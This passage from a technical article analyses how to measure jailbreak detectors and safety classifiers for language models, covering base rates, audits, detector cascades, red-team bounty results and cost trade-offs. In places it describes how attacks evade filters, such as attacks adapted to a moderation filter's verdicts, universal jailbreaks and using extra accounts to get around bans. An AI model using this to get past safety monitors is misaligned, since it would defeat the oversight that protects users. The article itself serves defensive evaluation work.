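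None of these studies provides a base rate for a commercial chatbot, and the refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues measured on Claude's traffic does not either, because it includes refusals of harmless requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, using an error rate that matches the deployment's harmless traffic. For the invented detector, the results are:

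| Base rate | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 99.8% | 98.9% | 90.7% |
| 1% | 85.8% | 47.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

An operator might hope to infer the base rate from the share of prompts that the detector flags. At the middle threshold that share is 1.09%, more than ten times the true base rate, because most flags are false. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

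π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

With the exact recall and FPR, the estimate is 0.1%. But if the operator thinks the FPR is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate is 0.21%, and if they think it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. A calibration set of 10,000 harmless prompts is too small to rule out either mistake, so the operator has to examine the prompts themselves.

### What the logs leave out

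Precision is easier to measure in production than recall. Reviewers could label 500 of the 10,890 prompts flagged at the middle threshold and would expect to find about 41 attacks, which gives a precision of 8.3% with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying precision by the number of flagged prompts gives an estimate of about 900 true positives.

To calculate recall, evaluators must also count the misses, which are among the prompts that nobody reviewed. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show how much a filter can miss, using a simple keyword filter for toxic comments. It removed 57,000 of 1.7 million comments with a precision of 58%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%, because about two thirds of the 100,000 toxic comments contained none of the keywords.

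When attacks are rare, a casual look at unflagged traffic would not reveal that a detector is missing them. At the middle threshold, 99.99% of the hypothetical detector's unflagged prompts are harmless. At the strict threshold, where it misses four times as many attacks, the figure is still 99.96%. For a detector that never flags anything, it would be 99.9%. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

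The same rarity limits random audits. At the middle threshold, 989,110 unflagged prompts contain 100 misses, so an audit of 10,000 would find about one on average. The operator's estimate of recall depends heavily on whether the audit finds one.

| Misses found in the audit | Probability | Estimated misses in all traffic | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90.1% |
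| 2 | 19% | 198 | 82.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 297 | 75.2% |

Even if the audit finds exactly one miss, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 62% to 99.7%. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require about 485,000 labels, nearly half of the unflagged prompts.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in real traffic than in a benchmark. If they wrongly label one harmless prompt in 1,000 as an attack, the audit will count about ten harmless prompts as missed attacks alongside one real miss, and the estimated recall will be about 45%. A second, independent review of every suspected miss takes little work because there are so few. It would not find attacks that both the detector and the first reviewers missed.

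### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients who screen positive are more likely than others to have the definitive test. They call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 biopsies confirm the disease. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan's recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is 50 out of 55, or 91%.

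A standard correction by Begg and Greenes takes the disease rate among the checked patients in each group and applies it to the whole group. About 67 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan should then have the disease, along with 50 of the 400 with a normal one. That makes recall 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the FPR falls from 42% to 9%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* confirms that checking only positive results tends to make both recall and FPR look higher than they are.

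For a jailbreak detector, the correction is

recall = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged prompts, and p and q are the shares of attacks that reviewers find in samples of each. It is valid only if the choice of which prompts to review within each group has nothing to do with whether they are attacks. User complaints fail this condition. Suppose complaints lead reviewers to 50 unflagged prompts, ten of them attacks. Ignoring the unreviewed traffic gives a recall of 900 out of 910, or 98.9%. Treating the 50 prompts as a random sample implies almost 200,000 misses and a recall below 0.5%. Neither figure is close to 90%.

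The correction is also unstable when reviewers find few misses. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, corrected recall is 57% with five false negatives among the 40 biopsies, 77% with two and 100% with none. They also discuss a cervical cancer study that found no false negatives and reported a corrected recall of 100%. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 false negatives had a corrected recall of 65%, and a count of 25 or 40 would have changed it by only three percentage points. The invented audit expects one miss, so its corrected recall would be unstable, as in the cervical cancer study.

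This bias is common even in medical testing, where researchers have studied it for decades. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies. Researchers make a related error when they use a better examination for positive results than for negative ones, which tends to make a test look better on both measures. Operators would risk the same error if people reviewed the flagged prompts and a language model reviewed the rest.

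### Sampling by score band

An audit can find more misses with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the unflagged prompts into bands by detector score, draws a random sample from each band, and weights each result by the number of prompts it represents.

The invented detector's loose threshold can divide the unflagged prompts into two bands. The 89,990 prompts that score between the loose and middle thresholds contain 80 misses, and the 899,120 that score lower contain 20. Suppose the operator labels 4,000 prompts from the upper band and 6,000 from the lower one. Each miss found in the upper band represents about 22 misses, and each one found in the lower band represents about 150. The operator can expect to find three or four misses, compared with about one in a uniform random sample of 10,000 unflagged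 prompts.

If the sample contains four misses in the upper band and none in the lower, the estimate is 90 misses and a recall of 90.9%. Without the weights, the same four misses in 10,000 prompts would give an estimate of 396 misses and a recall of 69.5%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) warns of this error when researchers oversample high-scoring items to estimate how common something is.

Here a stratified sample gives an estimate about as precise as one from a simple random sample twice the size. Wei and colleagues found a similar gain in simulations, where the best design reduced labelling by up to half and the worst did not reduce it. They recommend bands with equal numbers of items and a small pilot sample to decide how many labels each band needs. A weak scoring model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people still assign the final labels.

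The estimate depends on sampling every band, including the lowest scores, because some attack families score lower than most harmless prompts, as SAA did with HiddenDetect on Llama-3. Such attacks are hard to measure even when the operator samples the lowest scores. In the invented audit, finding one miss in the lower band would raise the estimate from 90 misses to 240 and lower recall to 79%. Using a different model to form the bands may help, because it may give high scores to attacks that the detector scores as harmless.

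### Planted attacks

Operators can avoid searching for rare misses by inserting known attacks into the traffic and counting how many the detector flags. Axelsson describes early tests of intrusion detectors that used this method. In one, researchers inserted intrusions into records of normal activity that came mostly from systems in real use. Another, for the US defence research agency DARPA, used simulated background traffic based on an air force base and a research institute.

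With 1,000 planted attacks, the operator can measure recall to within about two percentage points, and the test covers the whole production system, including timeouts and truncated inputs. But the result applies to real attacks only if the planted ones resemble them. In the DARPA tests, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Copying attacks from the operator's own flagged traffic would not help, because the detector has already caught them.

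The operator also has to exclude planted attacks from other statistics. Adding 1,000 of them to the million prompts would double the number of attacks and raise the measured precision at the middle threshold from 8.3% to 15.3%.

### The overlap of two detectors

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two detectors can serve as the two catches. If the first finds n_1 confirmed attacks, the second finds n_2, and m attacks appear in both sets, then

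estimated total = n_1 × n_2 / m

Suppose a second detector finds 500 attacks in the million prompts, and the invented detector flagged 450 of them. The estimated total is 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000 attacks, so the invented detector's estimated recall is 90%.

This works only if the second detector is as likely to find an attack that the first missed as one that it caught. But the same attacks will probably be easy for both to detect. If 490 of the 500 were in both sets, the estimated total would be 918 and recall would appear to be 98%, even though the true total was 1,000. Detectors that work on different principles are a better choice, such as the self-trained detector and the second monitor of Piet and colleagues. That monitor is designed to detect only successful attacks, however, so the overlap would be little help in estimating the number of failed ones.

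Even when independence is doubtful, the overlap can put an upper limit on recall. In the first case, the second detector found 50 attacks that the invented detector had missed, so the invented detector's recall cannot be higher than 900 out of 950, or 94.7%, whatever else is in the traffic.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the Begg and Greenes correction to several screening tests. With two detectors, the operator would estimate the share of attacks separately among prompts flagged by both, by only one and by neither. The operator would still need to randomly sample the last group, where the 50 remaining misses are harder to find than the original 100.

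## How many attacks pass a weak stage in a chain of detectors

Many operators run more than one detector, either because the best one costs too much to run on every prompt or because a single detector misses too many attacks. The system's recall also depends on the rule that combines the detectors' verdicts. Two detectors with recalls of 80% and 95% might together miss 24% of attacks if the system flags a prompt only when both detectors do, and 1% if it flags a prompt when either does.

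### When only flagged items go on

In a cascade, a cheap first detector examines everything and passes what it flags to a costlier second detector. The system blocks an item only if the second detector flags it too. Let r_1 be the recall of the first stage, and r_2|1 the share of attacks reaching the second stage that the second stage flags. Then

total recall = r_1 × r_2|1

If the first stage flags 80% of attacks and the second stage flags 95% of the attacks passed to it, total recall is 76%. A perfect second stage would raise total recall only to 80%, because the other 20% of attacks never reach it.

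Developers usually report a detector's recall on a full test set, not on the attacks that a particular first stage forwards to it. If the first stage forwards 80% of attacks to a detector that catches 95% of the full set, total recall is 75% when the forwarded attacks include all of the 5% that the detector misses, and 80% when they include none of them.

False-positive rates multiply in the same way:

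total FPR = f_1 × f_2|1

If the first stage flags 10% of harmless prompts and the second flags 2% of those, the chain's false positive rate is 0.2%. The second stage will usually flag a larger share of the harmless prompts it receives than it would of all harmless prompts, because the first stage passes on the ones that resemble attacks. Even so, the chain's false positive rate cannot exceed the rate the second stage would have if it examined every prompt at the same threshold.

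In this arrangement, the first stage's false positives use computing time but do not cause refusals by themselves. The table below uses the invented detector as the first stage for the million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks. The second stage flags 95% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless prompts that it receives.

| First-stage threshold | Prompts sent on | Attacks sent on | Total recall | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
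|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,599 | 600 | 57% | 20 | 96.6% |
| Middle | 10,890 | 900 | 85.5% | 200 | 81.1% |
| Loose | 100,880 | 980 | 93.1% | 1,998 | 31.8% |

At the loose threshold, only 1% of the invented detector's flags are correct, so it is unsuitable for blocking prompts by itself. As a first stage at that threshold, it sends only 10% of the traffic to the second stage and misses only 2% of the attacks. The strict threshold has far better precision, but it limits the chain's total recall to 60%. A weak first stage is therefore acceptable only if the operator sets its threshold for recall. The example simplifies by assuming that the second stage flags a fixed 2% of harmless prompts, since those that score above the strict threshold would probably trigger it more often than the rest.

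### When either detector can block

If both detectors examine everything and either one can block, an attack has to pass both. Let m_1 be the first detector's miss rate, and m_2|1 the share of those misses that the second detector also misses:

joint miss rate = m_1 × m_2|1

With separate miss rates of 20% and 5%, the joint rate is 1% if the errors are independent. But the separate rates are compatible with anything from 0% to 5%. The joint rate is 0% if the second detector catches everything the first one misses. It is 5% if the first detector also misses everything that the second one misses, in which case the first adds no protection. In general,

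joint miss rate = m_1 × m_2 + ρ × √(m_1 × (1 − m_1) × m_2 × (1 − m_2))

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. In this example, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the joint rate from 1% to 2.7%. The highest possible correlation is 0.46, which gives 5%.

The combined FPR is f_1 + f_2 minus the share of harmless prompts that both detectors flag. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag between 1% and 2%, or 1.99% if their errors are independent.

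Xin and colleagues ran most of their filters on both the prompt and the response, and their published figures can be used to test independence. The table shows four results for Mistral-7B, which gave a harmful answer to at least 85% of the attacks in each family shown.

| Attack family and filter | Missed at prompt | Missed at response | Would pass both if independent | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
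| AutoDAN, Llama Guard | 33% | 19% | 6.3% | 13% |
| PAIR, OpenAI moderation | 27% | 22% | 5.9% | 18% |
| ReNeLLM, Llama Guard | 15% | 13% | 2.0% | 7% |
| ReNeLLM, OpenAI moderation | 66% | 41% | 27.1% | 25% |

In three of the four cases, two to four times as many attacks passed both checks as would be expected if the checks were independent. Two checks by the same filter probably share more weaknesses than two different detectors would. The published figures also contain some errors. For PAIR on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard detects 99% of attacks at the prompt, so at most 1% could pass both checks, but the published pass rate is 29%.

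### The price of "at least one filter"

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested can be detected by at least one of their six filters, and that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. However, an operator has to choose filters before the attacks arrive, so getting this coverage means running all six and blocking whatever any of them flags, including every harmless prompt that any of them flags by mistake.

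The researchers measured FPR on harmless prompts written to match the topics of harmful ones. It was 5% for OpenAI's moderation filter, 6% for Llama Guard and for the prompt-injection detector InjecGuard, 12% for GradSafe and 14% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so a system that used all six filters would block them all. Without Prompt Guard, the combined FPR would be between 14% and 43%, or about 36% if the errors were independent.

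Prompt Guard's result may depend on which of its labels count as a flag. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta et al., 2026) counted both "injection" and "jailbreak" as flags and measured a false positive rate of 95% on its main test set.

The main finding holds without Prompt Guard, because o3 alone let through at most 9% of the attacks in any family on any of the seven models. But o3 had an FPR of 14% on the matched prompts and cost about one US cent per check. Llama Guard had less than half that FPR but let through as many as 48% of attacks in one family. The FPRs would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

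Most of the attacks were also designed without these filters in mind. Xin and colleagues tested a version of one attack, TAP, that took the verdict of OpenAI's moderation filter into account. With the filter in place, this change raised the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it reached with no filter. The average number of revision rounds rose from 2.03 to 3.42.

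Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that earlier studies mostly evaluated defences in isolation. They test combinations in which any guard can reject a request. Before measuring security, they discard combinations that worsen the model's answers to normal instructions. This partly accounts for false positives, but the instructions come from a general benchmark, so a combination that wrongly refuses only borderline requests could still score well.

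### Escalating only uncertain scores

In another kind of cascade, the first stage decides alone when it is confident. It blocks high scores, lets low scores through and escalates only those in between. Let a_high and a_mid be the shares of attacks with high and middle scores, and h_high and h_mid the same shares for harmless prompts. If r_2 and f_2 are the second stage's recall and FPR on the escalated items, then

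total recall = a_high + a_mid × r_2

total FPR = h_high + h_mid × f_2

However good the second stage is, recall cannot exceed a_high + a_mid and FPR cannot fall below h_high, because the second stage cannot correct the first stage's confident errors of either kind. If the first stage escalated every flag instead, the second stage could correct its false positives but not its misses.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a cascade built on a small security model from the author's company, Alias Robotics. The model's fast mode returns a probability in about 8 milliseconds without writing any text, and its slow mode writes out a verdict. Requests that score between 0.3 and 0.7 in the fast mode go to the slow mode. The test used 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, all with adversarial wording.

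| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | Recall | Harmless requests flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode alone, threshold 0.3 | 264 | 88.0% | 13 | 6.2% |
| Slow mode alone | 289 | 96.3% | 30 | 14.3% |
| Cascade | 279 | 93.0% | 32 | 15.2% |

The cascade did worse than the slow mode on both measures. It missed ten more attacks and produced two more false positives, though the difference in false positives could easily be chance. It used less compute, because it ran the slow mode on only 129 of the 510 requests.

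The cascade flagged more harmless requests than the fast mode alone because it used a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.3 outside the uncertain band. It therefore blocked requests that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 without review, even though the slow mode reviewed requests that scored higher. On the full set of 2,210 requests, the fast mode with a threshold of 0.2 had a recall of 95.5% and an FPR of 16.2%, compared with 94.4% and 14.8% for the cascade. The slow mode's review thus removed about 3 false positives but also cleared about 22 attacks that the fast mode had flagged.

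Escalation can also make results worse if the second stage is less accurate than the first. In recognising whether the model had refused a request, the fast mode was right 96.5% of the time, the slow mode 76.7%, and the cascade 82.3%. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that combining the modes helps when they make mistakes on different cases, but not when one is simply better.

However, having stages that make different mistakes is not enough if the first stage is confident in its wrong answers. GuardChain, a three-stage system built by Majhi and colleagues, first searches for fixed text patterns and then runs a decision-tree classifier on ordinary processors. A small language model, Mamba-130M, examines only the prompts that the classifier scores within 0.15 of its midpoint. On familiar data, only 23% of the errors made by Mamba and another lightweight classifier overlapped, so the two types seemed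 to complement each other.

On 3,196 attacks from five sources that the decision-tree classifier had not trained on, the first two stages missed 2,307. Mamba then caught 397 of these, leaving 1,910 misses and an overall recall of 40.2%. Mamba would have missed about 80 if it had run on every prompt. The paper states that all 2,307 attacks bypassed escalation, but the 397 that Mamba caught must have reached it, so at most 1,910 did. Most of the misses happened because the classifier was confidently wrong. Narrowing the escalation band from 0.15 to 0.05 on each side made this worse, lowering F1 from 0.573 to 0.478.

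The comparison of the cascade with Mamba alone has two weaknesses. The test had only 100 harmless prompts, of which Mamba flagged 42 and the cascade 7, so Mamba's higher recall came with a much higher FPR. The same version of Mamba was also used in every test, so it may have been trained on prompts from the five sources. Training on those sources raised the F1 of another model, Gemma-2-2B, from 0.795 to 0.997 on this test.

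### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade that sends everything the first stage flags to the second. The second stage was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as an exchange classifier, and the first was an internal model about a third of its size. They set the first stage's threshold for recall, so that it would flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming (attempts to break a system in order to test it). It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which they set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone.

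This cascade uses about 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, with 1/3 going to the first stage and 0.1 to the second. Raising the first stage's threshold would reduce only the 0.1 and would miss more attacks. The researchers instead looked for a first stage that needed less compute and chose a linear probe on the protected model's activations.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks produced a harmful answer that the probe failed to flag. This was better than the smaller of the two external classifiers and almost as good as the Haiku one, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A flag at any point in the response counted as a successful defence, so some harmful text could have appeared before the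 flag.

The probe also seemed to make different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. Their scores on jailbreak attempts had a lower rank correlation than the scores of the two external classifiers, though all three learned from the same kind of data. But rank correlation covers all attempts, while the joint miss rate depends on the few that both detectors score too low. The better evidence is that averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let fewer attacks through than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set itself, which favours the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

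The production system therefore combines the two scores instead of letting the second stage overrule the first. For each exchange that the probe escalates, it calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% and the classifier puts it at 20%, the logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the combined score corresponds to 64%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would flag this exchange, but a rule that required both detectors to flag it would let it through. A confident probe can therefore correct a miss by the classifier. No later stage corrects a miss by the probe, but the probe scores the response continuously, so it has many chances to escalate the exchange.

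From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been attacks, so the FPR was at most about 0.05%. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system needs about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade.

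Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, whose thresholds came from the rule with three limits on false positives. But their own version of that system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the next two systems they built refused less than the final one.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production refusals |
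|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

### A discovery rate is not a miss rate

The production system's rate of 0.005 per thousand queries counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attack strategies that obtain detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer qualifies if it contains at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The count excludes strategies that obtain five or fewer such answers, and attacks that the detector misses but the model refuses. The denominator includes every query a tester sent, whether or not it was a serious attempt. The rate therefore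 does not mean that the system misses one attack in 200,000.

Suppose testers send 100,000 queries, of which 40,000 are attacks, and the detector misses 8,000 of the attacks, a miss rate of 20%. If only one strategy among those misses gets more than five questions answered, the discovery rate is 0.01 per thousand queries. A detector that missed only 40 attacks would have a miss rate of 0.1%, but the same discovery rate if those 40 included one such strategy.

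The researchers counted a tester's queries only if the classifier refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people who were using the free access for something other than testing. This rule could also exclude a tester who almost always evaded the classifier.

The discovery rate measures how much work skilled, motivated people need to break a system as they learn from its responses, which a fixed test set cannot measure. Testers could earn up to $35,000, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% interval, from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, includes the rates of the other three systems. Even at the oldest system's rate, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

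Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, but the test conditions also changed. The systems protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. They also showed testers the old questions and grading rubrics, which should have made those two systems easier to attack.

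Anthropic developed the system and ran the tests that produced these rates. Its bounty programme found no attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme also found no universal jailbreak for the production system, but given the experts' success with the cascade, one may still exist. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, which tests of the classifiers alone would not reveal.

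### Passing a detector and obtaining a harmful answer

An attack that passes every detector still has to get an answer from the model, so the model's own refusals act as one more stage:

share of attacks that cause harm = miss rate × share of missed attacks that the model answers

In the earlier batch of 100 prompts, 50 were harmful requests in wrappers. The invented detector missed 6 of these (12%), and the model answered 5 of the 6, so harmful answers reached the user for 10% of the 50 requests. The model answered 40% of the 50 overall, and multiplying 12% by 40% would have predicted less than 5%. That estimate is too low because the wrappers that got past the detector also tended to work on the model.

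Multiplying the two rates can also give too high a figure. On Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 34% of prompts from the DrAttack family, and the model answered 67% of the prompts in that family. Multiplying these gives 23%, but only 15% of the prompts both passed Llama Guard and got a harmful answer, because Llama Guard caught a larger share of the prompts that worked on the model than of those that failed.

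When a paper reports only how often attacks pass the filters and how often they succeed without any, readers can calculate only a range for the share that do both and so cause harm. For TAP on Mistral-7B, 28% of attacks passed both of the OpenAI filter's checks and 98% succeeded without a filter, so between 26% and 28% must have done both. For DrAttack on Llama-2-7B, 40% passed and 14% succeeded without a filter, so the share that did both could be anything from 0% to 14%.

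## Weighing missed attacks against false positives

An operator may know how many attacks a detector misses and how many harmless prompts it blocks at each threshold. To choose a threshold, the operator also has to decide how many more harmless prompts they are willing to block to stop one more attack.

### Expected cost

One way to compare the two errors is to give each a cost. If C_miss is the average cost of a missed attack and C_fp the average cost of a false positive, then

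expected cost per prompt = π × m × C_miss + (1 − π) × f × C_fp

where π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the FPR. Only the ratio C = C_miss / C_fp affects the choice of threshold, so it is convenient to measure everything in false positives. The table does this for a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks.

| Setting | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Total cost if C = 10 | Total cost if C = 100 | Total cost if C = 5,000 |
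|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Strict | 400 | 999 | 4,999 | 40,999 | 2,000,999 |
| Middle | 100 | 9,990 | 10,990 | 19,990 | 509,990 |
| Loose | 20 | 99,900 | 100,100 | 101,900 | 199,900 |

Each of the three thresholds is the best for one of these ratios. If a miss is only as bad as ten false positives, the middle threshold is worse than having no detector.

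Moving from the strict to the middle threshold catches 300 more attacks and flags 8,991 more harmless prompts, or about 30 extra false positives for each extra attack caught. Moving from the middle to the loose threshold adds about 1,124 false positives for each extra attack caught. The middle threshold is the best of the three for any C between 30 and 1,124, so an operator who can tell that C falls in that range doesn't need its exact value. If C is above about 45,000, the best option by this measure is to flag every prompt, which amounts to closing the service.

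In general, lowering the threshold from point 1 to point 2 on the ROC curve reduces expected cost if

(r_2 − r_1) / (f_2 − f_1) > (1 − π) / (π × C)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two points. On a smooth curve that flattens towards the right, the best threshold is where the slope equals the right side. More frequent attacks or more harmful misses lower the right side, which makes a looser threshold better. If 1% of prompts were attacks instead of 0.1%, the number of extra false positives per additional attack caught would fall from 30 to about 3 in the first case and from 1,124 to about 111 in the second.

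For a single prompt with probability p of being an attack, flagging costs less than letting it through if

p > 1 / (1 + C)

If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false positive, an operator should flag any prompt with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. A 50% threshold would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

This rule applies to the prompts that a lower threshold adds, not to the average of all flagged prompts. Suppose C is 500, so the cut-off is about 0.2%. Only 0.09% of the prompts between the middle and loose thresholds are attacks, so flagging them does more harm than good, even though overall precision at the loose threshold is 1.0%.

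### Costs in intrusion detection

Security researchers worked out this calculation for intrusion detectors more than 20 years ago. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended an analysis they had published in 2001. They also allowed for an administrator who ignores an alarm or responds without one:

expected cost = min(π × m × C, (1 − π) × (1 − f)) + min(π × r × C, (1 − π) × f)

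The first term covers events without an alarm, where the administrator either does nothing or responds anyway, whichever leads to the smaller loss. The second term covers events with an alarm.

In one example, a missed intrusion is as bad as 500 false alarms. The detector, modelled on one from the 1998 DARPA tests, has five settings, with recall from 60% to 72% and false positive rates from 0.002% to 0.015%. Those tests had 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. At that base rate, the loosest setting is the best, with an expected harm per session equal to about 0.009 false alarms, compared with 0.013 for the strictest. If more than 0.71% of sessions were intrusions, it would be better to treat every session as an intrusion, because even sessions without an alarm would be too risky to ignore.

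Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the false alarm rate is enough to rank detectors. Axelsson's argument that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness still holds when attacks are rare, but how strict the limit should be depends on C, the cost of a missed attack relative to that of a false alarm. In a later paper, *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2004) again found that a detector's value depends on these costs and on how hostile its environment is.

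The costs of false alarms and misses are hard to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and slower service for users during the investigation as costs of a false alarm, and the damage and its repair as costs of a miss. They found that companies were reluctant to share such figures, and they recommend using an organisation's own records rather than industry surveys.

Most missed jailbreaks probably do little harm, but a very few could do a great deal. Suppose the model answers 40% of the attacks that the detector misses, one answer in 10,000 contributes to serious harm, and the operator considers that harm as bad as 10 million false positives. A miss is then as bad as 0.4 × 1/10,000 × 10 million = 400 false positives, and the middle threshold is best. If one answer in 1,000 contributes to such harm, a miss is as bad as 4,000 false positives, and the loose threshold is best.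 Nobody can currently measure that probability to within a factor of ten, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for a range of probabilities.

### What F1 and F-beta assume

The threshold with the highest F1 depends on the base rate, so using F1 doesn't remove the need to decide how bad each kind of error is. On the invented test set, the middle threshold has the highest F1. In the million prompts, the strict threshold does, although neither the detector nor the harm from an attack has changed. F1 there is 0.46 at the strict threshold, 0.15 at the middle one and 0.02 at the loose one.

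F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of all attacks and all flags. Adding a batch of prompts to those flagged therefore raises F1 only if

share of attacks in the batch > F1 / 2

Loosening a threshold raises F1 only if the share of attacks among the newly flagged prompts is above F1 / 2. At the strict threshold in real traffic, this cut-off is 23%, but only 3.2% of the prompts between the strict and middle thresholds are attacks. A 23% cut-off treats one miss as being as bad as about 3.3 false positives. At the middle threshold on the test set, the cut-off is 45%, which treats one miss as being as bad as about 1.2 false positives. Choosing a threshold by F1 therefore weights misses against false positives in a ratio that nobody chose and that changes with the base rate and the detector.

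F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

A β of 2 is a common choice when recall matters more than precision, and it weights each miss four times as heavily as a false positive. In the million prompts, F2 is still highest at the strict threshold, at 0.54 compared with 0.30 at the middle threshold. The middle threshold scores higher than the strict one only when β exceeds about 4.1.

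Even when β² equals the cost ratio, the threshold with the highest F-beta may not have the lowest total cost. If a miss counts as 20 false positives, total cost is 8,999 at the strict threshold and 11,990 at the middle one. But with β² = 20, F-beta is 0.58 at the strict threshold and 0.61 at the middle one. An operator who is willing to choose β could instead choose the cost ratio and calculate the expected cost directly.

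A nearly useless detector can also have a respectable F1. *GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) compares its jailbreak detector with TextDefense, an earlier method for finding adversarial text. On one dataset, TextDefense had an F1 of 66.4%, with 98.3% recall and 50.2% accuracy. If half of the prompts were attacks, it must have flagged about 98% of the harmless ones. Flagging every prompt in such a set would give an F1 of 66.7%.

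GuardNet did far better, with an F1 of 94.8% on its hardest dataset, but its precision of 90.3% and recall of 100% imply that it flagged roughly 11% of harmless prompts. With one attack per thousand prompts, its precision would be under 1% and its F1 about 2%.

### Repeated attempts and bans

With a recall of 90%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts gets past the detector at least once 87.8% of the time.

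Suppose the operator bans a user after three flags. The attacker then fails only if the detector flags the first three attempts, which happens 72.9% of the time, so the chance of success falls to 27.1%. This assumes that banned users cannot open new accounts. With seven accounts, an attacker would get at least 21 attempts, and the chance of success would rise to 89.1%.

Both figures change if the attempts are not independent. The table compares four groups of attackers. In each group, the detector misses an average of 10% of first attempts.

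| Attackers | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success with a ban after three flags |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 10% chance | 87.8% | 27.1% |
| One attacker in ten has a 55% chance per attempt, the others 5% | 67.7% | 21.9% |
| One attacker in ten always succeeds, the others never do | 10% | 10% |
| The chance rises by 5 percentage points after each flag | over 99.9% | 38.8% |

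When some attackers have better techniques than others, fewer succeed overall than if all were equally skilled, because repeated attempts add little for those who would succeed anyway. In the extreme case, a ban has no effect because the successful attackers never trigger a flag. Learning has the opposite effect, as it did with Chen and colleagues' revised prompt injections. A test set with one fixed attempt per attack cannot distinguish between these cases.

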